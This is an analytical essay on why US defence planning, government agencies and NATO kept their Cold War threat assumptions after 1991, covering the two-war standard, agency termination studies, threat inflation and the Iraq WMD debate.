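Under the second option, which became known as "win-hold-win", American forces would defeat one enemy while a smaller force stopped the other from advancing, then move on to win the second war. Larson and colleagues report that Aspin's team originally designed the force for this strategy. After members of Congress and allied governments criticised it, the administration adopted the two-war standard instead.

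The Pentagon now promised to win two wars at almost the same time, but the planned force hardly changed. The plan kept the same 10 active divisions and 20 fighter wings. It added another active carrier, a carrier for reserves and training, 15 National Guard brigades that would be ready to deploy sooner, and improvements in transport and weapons. Aspin's stated objection to win-hold-win was that it relied on tired troops to beat one enemy, travel thousands of miles and beat another. That was a real weakness, but the new standard relied on much the same troops. Powell had told Congress in February 1992 that two wars would stretch even the larger Base Force close to breaking point.

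In this case, officials started with the force and fitted the scenario to it. The budget limited the force, and within that limit the choice of scenario mostly determined what the Pentagon could say the force was for. Aspin published his report in October 1993, 22 months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What the auditors found in 1995

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) spent a year examining whether the planned force could do what Aspin said it could. Its *Bottom-Up Review* (1995) did not examine why the Pentagon had chosen to plan for two wars, how strong the likely enemies were, or how far allies could reduce the need for American troops. The Pentagon refused the auditors access to the inputs and results of its modelling, so they relied on interviews and other documents.

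One assumption was that units on peacekeeping missions could leave for a major war. The auditors found that some of these units, such as the transport companies that move cargo through ports, would have to stay behind to help the others leave. Combat aircraft could fly straight to the war, but their mechanics and spare parts would have to wait for transport planes that were already busy.

Aspin's planners had also assumed that scarce aircraft, such as the B-2 and the F-117 stealth fighter, would move from the first war to the second. They had no model of two nearly simultaneous wars. They worked out how many aircraft each war needed and assumed these moves would cover any shortage, but they did not calculate how many aircraft would move, when, or with what support.

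The plan for getting troops and equipment overseas relied heavily on a 1991 study, which had recommended up to 120 C-17 transport aircraft and more ships but concluded that this would not be enough for a second war. Aspin's planners expected to have 80 C-17s by 1999. In December 1993, two months after publishing the review, Aspin limited the programme to 40 because of cost and technical problems, and postponed the decision on buying more to late 1995.

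GAO's most detailed findings concerned the medical, engineering, supply and transport units that keep an army fighting. The review had used notional numbers for these. When GAO examined 17 types of unit in two actual war plans, it found the Army 238 units short for one of the wars alone. Army planners had also assigned 654 units to both wars at once. For the five types with the largest shortages, the Army was short 206 units for one war and 338 for two.

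The planners expected the 15 National Guard brigades to be ready within 90 days of a call-up. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had called up three Guard combat brigades and sent none of them, because many soldiers had not mastered basic skills. GAO reviewed 1992 and 1993 training data for seven Guard brigades and found that none had met its peacetime training goals. The Pentagon also cancelled a promised stealthy missile, and Congress refused to pay for a promised upgrade to the Navy's F-14 fighter.

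The two regional commands that would have fought the wars also had doubts, though they did not say the strategy was impossible. They expected less warning and a shorter gap between the wars than the Pentagon did, and they thought its scenario concentrated too much on the first war and did too little to deter the second.

The Pentagon replied that GAO had confused broad planning for a future force with detailed war plans, and that its leaders had known the limits of a seven-month review. The first point is reasonable, since planners cannot schedule port companies for a hypothetical war. But the Pentagon itself began studying most of these questions after publishing its conclusions. Larson and colleagues later found that some of the transport improvements planned for 1999 were not in place by then, which supports GAO's criticism.

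Because GAO took the two wars as given, its audit could not have shown that a second war had become unlikely, and its findings mostly pointed towards buying more transport and support units. It did acknowledge that the Pentagon might need to change the strategy.

### The two-war standard survives in 1997

Congress ordered another review for 1997, the first Quadrennial Defense Review. By then American forces had intervened in Somalia, Haiti and the Balkans and were patrolling the skies over Iraq. Cohen reports that Joint Staff analyses at the time attributed most of the demands on the force to long, low-intensity operations like these. Planners had treated such operations as lesser cases that a force built for major wars could handle.

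The officials who wrote the review considered replacing the two-war standard. In interviews with the RAND author Cohen about 20 years later, former officials recalled that the alternatives set off infighting because each would have helped some services and hurt others. They concluded that changing the standard was too difficult. Defence Secretary William Cohen publicly gave a different reason for keeping it, saying that it "signals our resolve to friends and foes alike".

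The interviews are anonymous and may be coloured by hindsight, but they are direct evidence of inertia, which is usually hard to find. The public justification may also have been sincere, since the standard could have been both useful as a signal and too awkward to change.

Analysts at the Pentagon's own National Defense University judged that the threats from Iraq and North Korea were diminishing. They noted that Iraq had been unable to replace its damaged and ageing weapons, and judged that an all-out North Korean attack could be suicidal. They concluded that preparing for two nearly simultaneous wars was "less important than in the past". Isenberg (1998) quotes their report in *The Quadrennial Defense Review*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

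The review kept the 10 active Army divisions, 20 fighter wings and 12 carriers, on a budget that would stay at about $250 billion a year. To save money, it cut active troops by 60,000, reserves by about 55,000 and civilian staff by about 80,000. The Navy's attack submarines went from 73 to 50 and its surface warships from 128 to 116. The Air Force would buy 339 F-22 fighters instead of 438, and planned purchases of the Navy's new F/A-18 fell from 1,000 to 548.

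### The Cold War force made smaller, or a sound hedge

Conetta called the new force the Cold War posture "writ small". The Pentagon still prepared for large battles against tank armies, much like those it had once expected in Germany, and relied on heavy divisions, large carriers and expensive piloted aircraft. It said its new strategy was to send forces from the United States instead of stationing them abroad, but the share of active troops based at home rose only from 75% to 79%. He thought cutting personnel by about a third was modest, given that the Soviet Union and its allies could have mobilised eight million soldiers.

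Larson and colleagues at RAND, who had no stake in smaller budgets, support his charge about the type of war. They found that all three reviews assumed that the most important mission for conventional forces was to stop large mechanised armies from crossing borders. His charge about size is harder to settle because it compares American forces with those of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Even without a Soviet rival, the United States might still need a large military to protect allies on several continents.

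Aspin defended the two-war standard by arguing that a second aggressor might see an opening if one war tied down the whole American military. With a force that could win only one war at a time, he argued, the United States would have to scale back or end some of its defence treaties. He also wanted a margin in case a future enemy, or a coalition of enemies, proved stronger than expected.

The deterrence argument is plausible but almost impossible to test. No second major war broke out in the 1990s, as one would expect if deterrence worked, but also if nobody had intended to start one.

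Aspin argues for a margin because planners predict wars badly. He notes in his report that most of the bases used in the 1991 Gulf War dated from the 1980s, when planners had expected a Soviet invasion through Iran. The scenario that Wolfowitz defended had been wrong about the enemy, but planning for it had put the bases in a useful place. Cohen likewise concludes that small changes to forces might be sensible, given the American record of predicting threats.

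It's hard to know when to give up such a hedge. It protects against an adversary nobody has identified, so a decline in Iraq or North Korea doesn't show that it's unnecessary. In Dewar and colleagues' terms, it has no signpost. Another drawback was that the military prepared for two tank wars but spent the decade on peacekeeping. Larson and colleagues cite estimates that these operations eventually took up as many forces as a major war. By the autumn of 1998 the service chiefs were reporting serious problems with readiness.

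### Nuclear targets in Russia

Nuclear planning follows a similar procedure. Officials decide what the weapons must be able to destroy, planners turn that guidance into a list of targets, and the list helps determine how many warheads the country needs. The list of targets in Russia was secret, so the public record of the 1990s is much more reliable about the weapons than about the targets.

Aspin left nuclear forces to a separate study, which became the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, but his 1993 report had already made the case for a hedge. He wrote that the danger of a massive nuclear attack on the United States was lower than it had been for many years, but that Moscow still controlled tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, Russia's political future was highly uncertain, and the cuts agreed in the START I and START II arms treaties would take almost ten years to complete. He concluded that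 the United States should stay within the treaty limits while keeping the ability to add weapons back if events became threatening.

By 1993 the United States had removed more than 3,500 warheads from missiles due for elimination under START I, about 90% of the required total. The report called for 500 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 18 missile submarines, up to 94 B-52 bombers and 20 B-2s by 2003. Powell had proposed almost the same missile and submarine numbers in November 1989, before the Soviet Union collapsed. He wanted to cut land-based missiles from 1,000 to 500 and missile submarines from 34 to between 18 and 20.

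The 1994 review kept the hedge, and according to Isenberg the nuclear part of the 1997 review was not much different. He quotes Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon and White House official, who had expected this because he understood that the same people would do both reviews and would start from the force and targeting requirements set by past presidents. If Halperin was right, the reviewers could adjust the number of weapons, but only a president could reopen the question of why the United States still needed to be able to destroy particular things in Russia.

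The nuclear hedge was nevertheless better reasoned than the two-war standard. Aspin named the danger, an anti-Western takeover in Moscow, and developments that anyone could check, such as ratification of START II and the decisions of Ukraine and Kazakhstan to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Both countries had joined by the end of 1994, but the Russian parliament had still not ratified START II when the Pentagon finished its 1997 review. Russia's intent had changed far more than its capability, and it could still destroy the United States. That justified keeping a large arsenal for some years, but it was a weaker reason to leave old targeting requirements unexamined.

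### How much of the force was persistence

The three reviews together cut a great deal:

| | 1989–90 | Base Force | 1993 review | 1997 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 2.07 million | 1.6 million | about 1.42 million | 1.36 million |
| Active Army divisions | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Aircraft carriers | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The Pentagon adjusted its forces to the end of the Cold War. Active troops fell by about a third and active Army divisions by 44%. About two-thirds of the troop cut was already in the Base Force plan, which Powell conceived while the Soviet Union still existed.

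Spending fell less than the size of the force. Conetta put the fall in spending at about 22% from the average for 1975 to 1990, and Isenberg estimated that real spending in 1998 was about 80% of an average Cold War year. Bases closed more slowly than units. The Defence Secretary said in 1997 that the force structure had shrunk by roughly 33% and infrastructure by 21%, according to DVIDS, the military's news service.

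In Aspin's table of options, the two-war standard required two more active divisions, four more carriers and four more fighter wings than the option of winning one war. Dropping the standard would therefore have cut roughly a fifth of the divisions and fighter wings and a third of the carriers. The one-war option kept eight divisions, although by Aspin's own estimate one war needed only four or five. He allowed for sending two more if the war went badly, and some units had to stay overseas in peacetime. Still, Conetta had reason to complain that official studies offered politicians a narrow range of choices.

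The Pentagon was slowest to change the kind of war it prepared for. Its planners replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea fairly quickly, but they kept planning for massed armour and so kept most of the same kinds of units. Cohen found that, across the dozen or so defence reviews since 1989, budget cuts drove decisions more than events abroad did, at least in the short term. If so, some of the apparently quick adjustment in the early 1990s was a response to the federal deficit, and the cuts might have been smaller in a richer decade.

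The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010) found that the ideas behind American defence strategy had changed substantially since 1990, but that the 2010 review planned only minimal changes to the forces. By then, according to Cohen, the armed services and their supporters in Congress had come to use the two-war standard as a floor in budget debates. Independent panels later treated Aspin's 1993 force as the minimum the country needed, although conservatives had attacked it in 1993 as too small.

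## Why security organisations survive the end of their first mission

Nobody proposed closing the Pentagon when the Soviet Union dissolved, because a large country needs armed forces whoever its enemies are. A body created to deal with one adversary is in a weaker position when that adversary disappears. Political scientists have counted government agencies and found that the common belief that they never die is mostly wrong, so the survival of such a body is not a safe assumption.

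### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) made the best-known early count. It compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 had ended, about 15% of the original agencies. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) used the federal government's directory to follow 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but it is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

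The two counts cover different periods, so comparing them requires a hazard rate, the chance that an agency open at the start of a year closes during that year. Suppose 100 agencies open together and 10 close in the first year. The hazard rate is 10%. If 9 close in the second year, the rate is still 10%, because only 90 were left. If another 9 close in the third year, the rate rises to about 11%, because only 81 were left.

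Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,500 years or so, and 251 of them ended, which gives a termination rate of just under 4% a year. Kaufman's figures imply a rate of about a third of 1% a year. At Kaufman's rate, 85 of 100 agencies would survive 50 years, compared with 13 at 4%.

Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's method. His two lists leave out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. The agencies on the 1923 list were also unusually durable, because weaker ones had already closed. If a government founded ten agencies every year, five fragile ones with a 20% chance of closing in any year and five sturdy ones with a 1% chance, then after 50 years about 25 fragile and nearly 200 sturdy agencies would be open. Almost nine in ten agencies on a list made that year would be sturdy, although the government had founded equal numbers of each.

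Part of the gap may be real. Kaufman looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis accepts that agencies from before 1933 may have lasted longer, because Congress created more of them by statute. He also counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and functions as a unit, even when some of its staff and tasks continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. His figure therefore measures how often governments close organisations, which they do more often than they give up the work.

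Comparisons with companies and other organisations are rough and depend heavily on what each study counts as an ending. *The mortality of companies* (West, Bettencourt and Daepp, 2015) found that half of listed North American companies disappear within about ten years, whatever their age. This implies a hazard rate of nearly 7% a year, which would make federal agencies more durable than companies. But Glor (2013) reviewed published studies of many kinds of organisation and found the highest average mortality among American federal agencies.

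### When politicians close an agency

An older theory, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, held that an agency is most at risk when it is new and grows steadily safer as it gains supporters. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposed a different pattern. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or follow instructions. Evidence arrives only occasionally, from a scandal or an obvious failure. Closing the agency costs money and is almost impossible to reverse, so the politician waits until the evidence is bad enough to outweigh both the cost of closing it and the value of learning more.

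The hazard rate, the chance that a surviving agency closes in a given year, starts near zero because nobody has evidence against a new agency. It rises as the bad agencies fail in public. Later it falls, because the agencies that remain have mostly done well, and some never do badly enough to close.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies, excluding those that were temporary by design; 227 of the 398 had ended. They could reject Downs's steady decline in the risk of termination, but they were less sure when that risk peaks. Their abstract puts the peak at five years and their conclusion at twelve, and in one of their estimates the risk is as high in the second year as in the fifth.

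Politics affected an agency's risk of termination at every age. Lewis found that the hazard rate rose by about two-thirds when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies based on statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures in years of large deficits, which they attribute to the upfront cost of closing an agency.

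The two studies show that governments do close agencies, often because an agency's opponents have won an election. Neither recorded whether the problem an agency was meant to solve had gone away, so they can't show whether the loss of an adversary makes closure more likely. Evidence on that has to come from individual cases.

### From old skills to a new threat

Survival usually starts with staff and equipment that can serve another purpose. A planner who knows how to move tanks through a port can do the same for food aid, while someone who maintains one type of missile has fewer options. The people whose jobs are at risk, and the politicians and companies that benefit from their work, then look for another problem that needs the same skills. Finally, they describe the danger in broader terms so that it calls for the capacity they already have.

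The United States created the Federal Energy Administration in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and expected to need it for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) says the agency outlasted the embargo by adopting the goal of energy independence, which meant protecting the country from any future embargo and had no end date. The magazine was mocking the agency, but the broader danger was real, and oil prices rose sharply again in 1979, so a new threat description can suit the organisation that adopts it and still be correct.

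Officials are making ordinary policy when they identify a new danger and then find that an existing organisation could handle it. If they instead start with the organisation and look for a danger, as Aspin's staff did in 1993 when they kept the planned force and changed the strategy it served, their description of the danger is weaker evidence that it exists.

### What NATO kept and what it dropped

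Earlier coalitions broke up soon after winning. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* points out that the alliance against Imperial Germany had ended by 1920, and that the American–Soviet partnership lasted only a few months after the Second World War. Several prominent scholars expected NATO to break up too after the Cold War.

McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, considered an explanation from the study of organisations, that they have "strong survival instincts". Staff and suppliers have an interest in keeping an organisation going because their careers and contracts depend on it. McCalla thought this explanation helped account for NATO's survival but could not be enough, because NATO lasts only as long as its members want it. He looked for the rest of the answer in the members' wider relationship, in which NATO was one of many ties.

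Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, asked which of NATO's assets (its rules, procedures and shared capabilities) the members could still use. She distinguished general assets, which work for many purposes, from specific assets, which suit only one. As a military example, she compared aircraft carriers, which can sail to any conflict, with American naval bases in the western Pacific, which keep their value only if a threat remains nearby.

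Wallander sorted NATO's Cold War assets into three groups. The general assets included the North Atlantic Council, where members consult and make decisions, and SHAPE, the joint military command in Belgium. The assets specific to the Soviet threat included nuclear plans for stopping an invasion and large forces stationed near the border between the two Germanies. The third group was for managing mistrust among members. West Germany, for example, rearmed within the joint command and agreed not to create its own general staff. Wallander predicted that members would drop the Soviet-specific assets and build on the other two groups.

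| | 1990 | By 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops in Europe | 325,000 | 100,000 |
| Forces at the stated readiness | 70–90%, within two days | 35–60%, within 30 days |
| Theatre nuclear forces | Cold War level | 80% lower |
| Command headquarters | 65 | 20 |
| North Atlantic Council | in place | in place, with forums for non-members added |

After the Cold War, NATO adapted much of what it had built to new uses. It cut the forces it had designed to stop a Soviet invasion, and used its joint command for peacekeeping in Bosnia from the end of 1995. It trained non-members in its procedures through the Partnership for Peace programme, and admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Even routine procedures remained useful, such as the "silence procedure", under which the secretary-general circulates a proposal that takes effect unless a member objects. This makes it easier for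 many governments to agree.

The evidence also supports McCalla's doubts about survival instincts. Wallander found that political and military circles were deeply reluctant to get involved in the Yugoslav wars in 1992 and 1993. If self-preservation had driven NATO, its officers should have welcomed the wars as a new mission. SHAPE at first resisted sharing its procedures with the countries joining Partnership for Peace, because it had spent forty years keeping them secret from those countries. It gave way for practical reasons, such as the need for fuel hoses and nozzles that fitted together.

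The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, credits NATO's own officials with a larger and often overlooked part in the alliance's adaptation. This can fit with an account that emphasises the member states, since they may have decided that NATO should change before officials worked out how.

Wallander's explanation is weaker as a forecast because it is hard to tell in advance which assets are general. The joint command looked suited only to collective defence until the operation in Bosnia showed it had other uses. Her evidence comes partly from interviews with American officials who had worked on the changes and had some reason to describe them as a sensible use of what NATO already had. These officials also told her that NATO survived its first few years after the Cold War through inertia, American determination and a widespread feeling that it must not disappear.

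The Warsaw Pact is a useful check on both explanations. It also had a joint command, but its members wanted to leave, and it dissolved in 1991. An organisation with reusable assets still needs members who want to reuse them. NATO has had to rely on its members' support again more recently. *Regime change and the breaking of alliances*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes the alarm among European leaders when Donald Trump's second administration cast doubt on America's commitment to defending them.

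### When the organisation outlives the assumption

NATO changed its official description of the threat before the Soviet Union dissolved. In July 1990, eight months after the Berlin Wall fell, its leaders declared that they no longer considered the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact adversaries. A new strategy in November 1991 listed ethnic rivalries and territorial disputes in central and eastern Europe among the new dangers, and described the remaining risks as "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional".

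Practice took longer to change, and about four years passed between the new strategy and the Bosnia deployment. Williams, in *Crisis Management versus Collective Defense*, argues that few people appreciate how hard it was for NATO to rebuild its procedures for crisis intervention. *Strategic Change for NATO* (1999), a thesis, treats the changes as small steps from existing patterns. Another thesis, *NATO and organizational change*, goes further and argues that members changed the organisation to preserve its benefits while keeping their old beliefs.

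That last claim is too strong for the military plans. Troop numbers and nuclear plans had depended on the assumption of a Soviet invasion, which made it load-bearing in Dewar's sense, and members cut both heavily. The claim is more persuasive for the treaty's Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Wallander lists this among the assets specific to an external threat, yet no member gave it up. It was easy to keep because it names no enemy. Keeping it was also partly a hedge, since American officials worried about even a small chance that Russia would become a threat again, and Russia's later attacks on Ukraine gave it new importance.

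An organisation's survival is poor evidence that its original threat assumption has survived. Governments can also close an organisation while still believing in the threat. In 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, folded the agency's separate Iran and Korea centres into regional ones, although neither Iran nor North Korea had become friendlier. Western governments did dissolve one Cold War body, CoCom, in 1994, after its adversary had gone.

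### Bodies built around competition with China

American officials and legislators have created several bodies to deal with China. Lewis's hazard rates apply to them only loosely, because he left out Congress and any office too small for the federal directory. Wallander's distinction is more useful if we separate assets specific to China as a country from those specific to hostility towards it. Only the second kind would lose their purpose if relations improved.

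| Body | Basis | Assets useful after a thaw | Assets specific to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | House resolution, 2023 | Investigators, hearings | Its name and mandate |
| US–China Economic and Security Review Commission | Statute, 2000 | Research on trade and security | Few |
| CIA's China Mission Center | Director's decision, 2021 | Language skills, sources, analysts | Some operations, high priority for money and staff |
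| State Department's Office of China Coordination | Secretary's decision, 2022 | Diplomats who know China | Work on countering Chinese influence |

BIS, which writes the chip controls, has mostly general assets. Its licensing officers and enforcement agents can apply export rules to any country, and it would still have work if every China-specific rule disappeared.

The CIA and State Department offices have mainly country-specific assets. A government needs Chinese speakers and experts on the Communist Party at least as much when it is negotiating with Beijing as when it is confronting it, so the staff would probably keep their work after a thaw, even if a future director or secretary merged the offices into larger ones. Each office rests on executive action, which in Lewis's data made an agency about twice as likely to end. The review commission is better protected, because it rests on a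 statute and the trading relationship it covers would continue in friendlier times.

Officials can also keep a programme's work going by defining the threat more broadly. In February 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage begun in 2018, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. The department moved the work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, so prosecutors could keep bringing cases involving China under a new name.

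The select committee has less room to take on a new mission, because the House wrote strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party into its title and gave it no power to take up legislation. Its investigators could work for any other committee, but its members can't change its mission without another vote of the House. The House created it by 365 votes to 65, so a change of majority is probably less dangerous to it than to most of the agencies Lewis studied. But its authority ends with each two-year Congress. The House renewed it in January 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the next House renews it again.

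## Threat inflation and the politics of lowering a threat

The House created its China committee by a margin of 300 votes, and the members who supported it took little political risk. A vote to declare that China had become less dangerous would be much harder to win. Elected politicians can prolong a threat assumption by exaggerating the danger, or by leaving it to others to say that the danger has passed.

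Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book of essays on fear in American foreign policy, define threat inflation as an attempt by political leaders and other elites to make people more worried about a danger than "disinterested analysis would justify". Few people are well placed to say what disinterested analysis would conclude. Most information about foreign weapons comes from governments, and many of the people who can interpret it work for a defence ministry, a contractor or an institute that one of them funds. Outsiders with no stake in the answer usually can't see the secret evidence.

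Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, made the idea easier to apply by listing four signs of inflation. One is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, so identifying it still depends on experts. Anyone can check for the other three by reading the arguments. Officials may assume the worst on a range of unrelated issues, accept weaker evidence for danger than against it, or argue in a circle. Members of George W. Bush's administration argued in a circle when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

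Some people who overstate a danger sincerely believe what they say. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Rosenberg (2025) therefore separates knowing exaggeration from "threat emphasis", in which speakers try to make the public as worried as they are. Telling the two apart usually requires private documents.

### The Iraq debate of 2002 and 2003

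Until 2002 most American officials and experts thought that the United States could contain Iraq. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because doing so would bring "national obliteration". Iraq changed little over the next two years. In Singer's terms, the administration raised its public estimate of Iraqi intent, presenting Saddam as willing to attack Americans at almost any risk to himself. It also claimed that he was close to having a nuclear bomb. An intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged him unlikely to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction unless provoked.

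Kaufmann uses voting theory to explain why the new description succeeded. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters think the United States can contain Iraq within its region, while 40 want to overthrow Saddam. Hawks will struggle to change the minds of the 60. But if 30 of those 60 would also support a war to prevent a direct attack on American cities, the hawks can make that the subject of the debate and win by 70 to 30 without changing anyone's view of containment. Support for an invasion actually rose less than this, from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

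Control of intelligence made the case against Iraq convincing. Only the White House can both see all the secret evidence and choose what to release. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration published part of the October 2002 intelligence estimate and withheld 40 caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for a nuclear programme. The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

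A White House aide wanted the president's 2003 State of the Union address to include a story that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. A CIA specialist told the aide that the story was not credible, but under pressure agreed that the British had once reported it, and Bush attributed it to them. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned what the administration said about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme.

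Other scholars think that officials were mostly mistaken. In a 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's book, Sarah Kreps contrasts Kaufmann's chapter with one by Jervis. Jervis argues that almost everyone read the ambiguous evidence in the same way because Saddam had used chemical weapons, pursued nuclear ones for decades and obstructed inspectors. This explains the claims about chemical and biological weapons well, and Kaufmann accepts that many experts thought Iraq might have active programmes.

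Jervis's account fits the nuclear claims less well. International inspectors worked almost unhindered in Iraq for nearly four months from December 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Anyone who had made an honest mistake could have corrected it then. Instead, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the head of the inspecting agency was wrong.

*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 explains the failed debate over the Iraq war. In Kreps's summary, Cramer argues instead that Democrats voted for war because American norms of patriotism required them to look strong. The explanation matters for how a threat assumption ends, because a new president can open files that a predecessor kept secret but still faces the same pressure from patriotic norms.

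Saddam lost power in April 2003, and in January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, said he did not think they had existed. Between 55% and 69% of Americans had believed before the war that Iraq had such weapons, and in the spring of 2004, 57% still believed that it had possessed them. The belief that Saddam had helped the September 11 attackers fell further, from between 45% and 66% to 36%, though pollsters did not always ask the same question. Approval of Bush's handling of the war dropped from 71% to below 50%, a fall Kaufmann attributes to casualties and continued fighting.

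On this evidence, open debate rarely ends a threat assumption by itself. Kaufmann's argument implies that a president could end one by changing the subject again, as House Republicans did when they presented sanctions relief for Syria as a way to shut out China and Russia. But this would be harder than raising a threat because, as Kaufmann points out, patriotism makes it difficult to argue in public that a foreign opponent may not be hostile.

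### Concentrated benefits and dispersed costs

Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, explains threat inflation by who gains and who pays. Suppose a weapons programme costs $3 billion a year, or $20 for each of 150 million taxpayers, and supports 10,000 jobs in three congressional districts. Few taxpayers will study a foreign missile force to save $20. The workers, their employer and their representatives have every reason to learn the case for the programme and repeat it. Friedman expects the response to a danger to depend on how its costs and benefits fall:

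| Benefits of responding | Costs of responding | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Expensive and aggressive policy |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Little response |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Controversy and a more balanced policy |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | Indifference |

In this account, fears outlast dangers because the groups that formed around a danger survive it. These groups may even issue more warnings as the danger fades, because their budgets are at risk if it disappears. New politicians who grow up hearing the warnings learn to repeat them, so the fear can persist without anyone lying. Friedman compares such warnings to telling a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. Analysts who hope for government jobs likewise tend to write about how to meet a threat and seldom ask how serious it is.

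The theory predicts that a threat assumption will weaken once it places a noticeable burden on somebody. Young men who faced the draft learned more about the Vietnam War and were more likely to oppose it. Presidents, who usually repeat what the security agencies say, have reason to play a threat down when they want to cut the defence budget, end a conflict or move money to a newer danger. That fits the Pentagon's experience around 1990, when federal budget pressure did much to shrink the Cold War force.

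Rivalry between the armed services does little to check threat inflation. The Air Force could expose the Army's exaggerations, but since the 1960s each service has received roughly the same share of the defence budget every year. They all gain more from a larger total than from attacking one another's claims.

American controls on chip exports are a different case, because a few large companies lose sales. Friedman names export industries among the groups with a motive to downplay a threat when the response would deprive them of a market. His theory therefore predicts a fight over chip controls in which one side exaggerates the threat and the other understates it.

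The theory is less useful for deciding whether a particular warning is false. Nearly every defence policy benefits somebody, so a critic can usually find an interested party. A shipyard would support a larger navy whether or not the country needed one.

### Treating one event as the start of a series

John Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, blames much exaggeration of threats on people taking one shocking event as the first of many, when extreme events often prove to be "aberrations, rather than harbingers". When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman concluded that communism had turned from subversion to armed conquest, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the attack was a feint before a general war in Europe. No such war followed. In 1960, three years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the CIA projected that the Soviet economy might be three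 times the size of the American one by 2000.

If he is right, years without an attack do little to end a threat assumption, because people notice an attack but not its absence. Terrorism specialists warned in 2004 of a major attack around the Athens Olympics, the American party conventions or the presidential election. None came, and some then argued that the months after the election had become especially dangerous. The experts Tetlock studied had also defended failed forecasts by moving the predicted date.

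Old fears can also give way to new ones. James Woolsey, about to become CIA director in 1993, told senators that the United States had slain a large dragon and now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. In New York, fear of crime rose in the mid-1990s while crime was falling. Mueller suspects that residents eventually felt safer more because the city had cleared away graffiti and beggars than because of the statistics. A government that wants the public to stop fearing an old adversary may therefore need visible changes, much as Reagan needed his meetings with Gorbachev.

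A second event may fail to happen because governments responded to the first, which is a difficulty for Mueller's argument. He accepts that a communist success in Korea might have encouraged more invasions, and that Western aid and alliances may have helped keep communists out of power in Western Europe. He also notes that the September 11 attack was al-Qaeda's second attempt to destroy the World Trade Center. Dismissing the first attempt, in 1993, as an aberration would have been a serious mistake.

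### Why lowering a threat costs a politician more

Mueller observes that people who predict disaster can always say that their warning prevented it, while people who wrongly predict safety have no such excuse. Politicians face the same imbalance. Suppose that one who declares a threat over, and then sees it return, loses 50 times as much support as one who needlessly keeps an old warning in place. If p is the chance that the threat returns, keeping the warning is the safer choice whenever

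50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 2%. Now suppose that the country would lose only five times as much from being unprepared as from staying needlessly prepared. It should keep the warning only if p is above about 17%. Between 2% and 17%, the politician has a personal reason to keep an assumption that the country would do better to drop. These ratios are invented, and for a threat such as nuclear war the country's ratio could easily be higher than the politician's.

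The timing of a decision can matter as much as its content. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* recounts that Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon in 1971 to delay the end of the Vietnam War so that any bad results would come too late to affect the next election.

Politicians can also trap themselves by inflating a threat. Truman won money for Greece and Turkey in 1947 by describing communism as a global threat. Republicans then asked why he was doing so little for the Chinese Nationalists, who were losing a civil war to the communists. According to Rosenberg, Truman approved aid for them in 1948 to protect his programme for rebuilding Europe, although he thought they would waste it. After the Nationalists' defeat, the charge that Truman had "lost" China influenced Lyndon Johnson's decision to stay in Vietnam.

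According to an old saying, only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea with survey experiments. In such experiments, respondents judge the actions of a hypothetical president who is randomly given a reputation as a hawk or a dove. Because the rest of the story is the same, any difference in their answers must come from the reputation.

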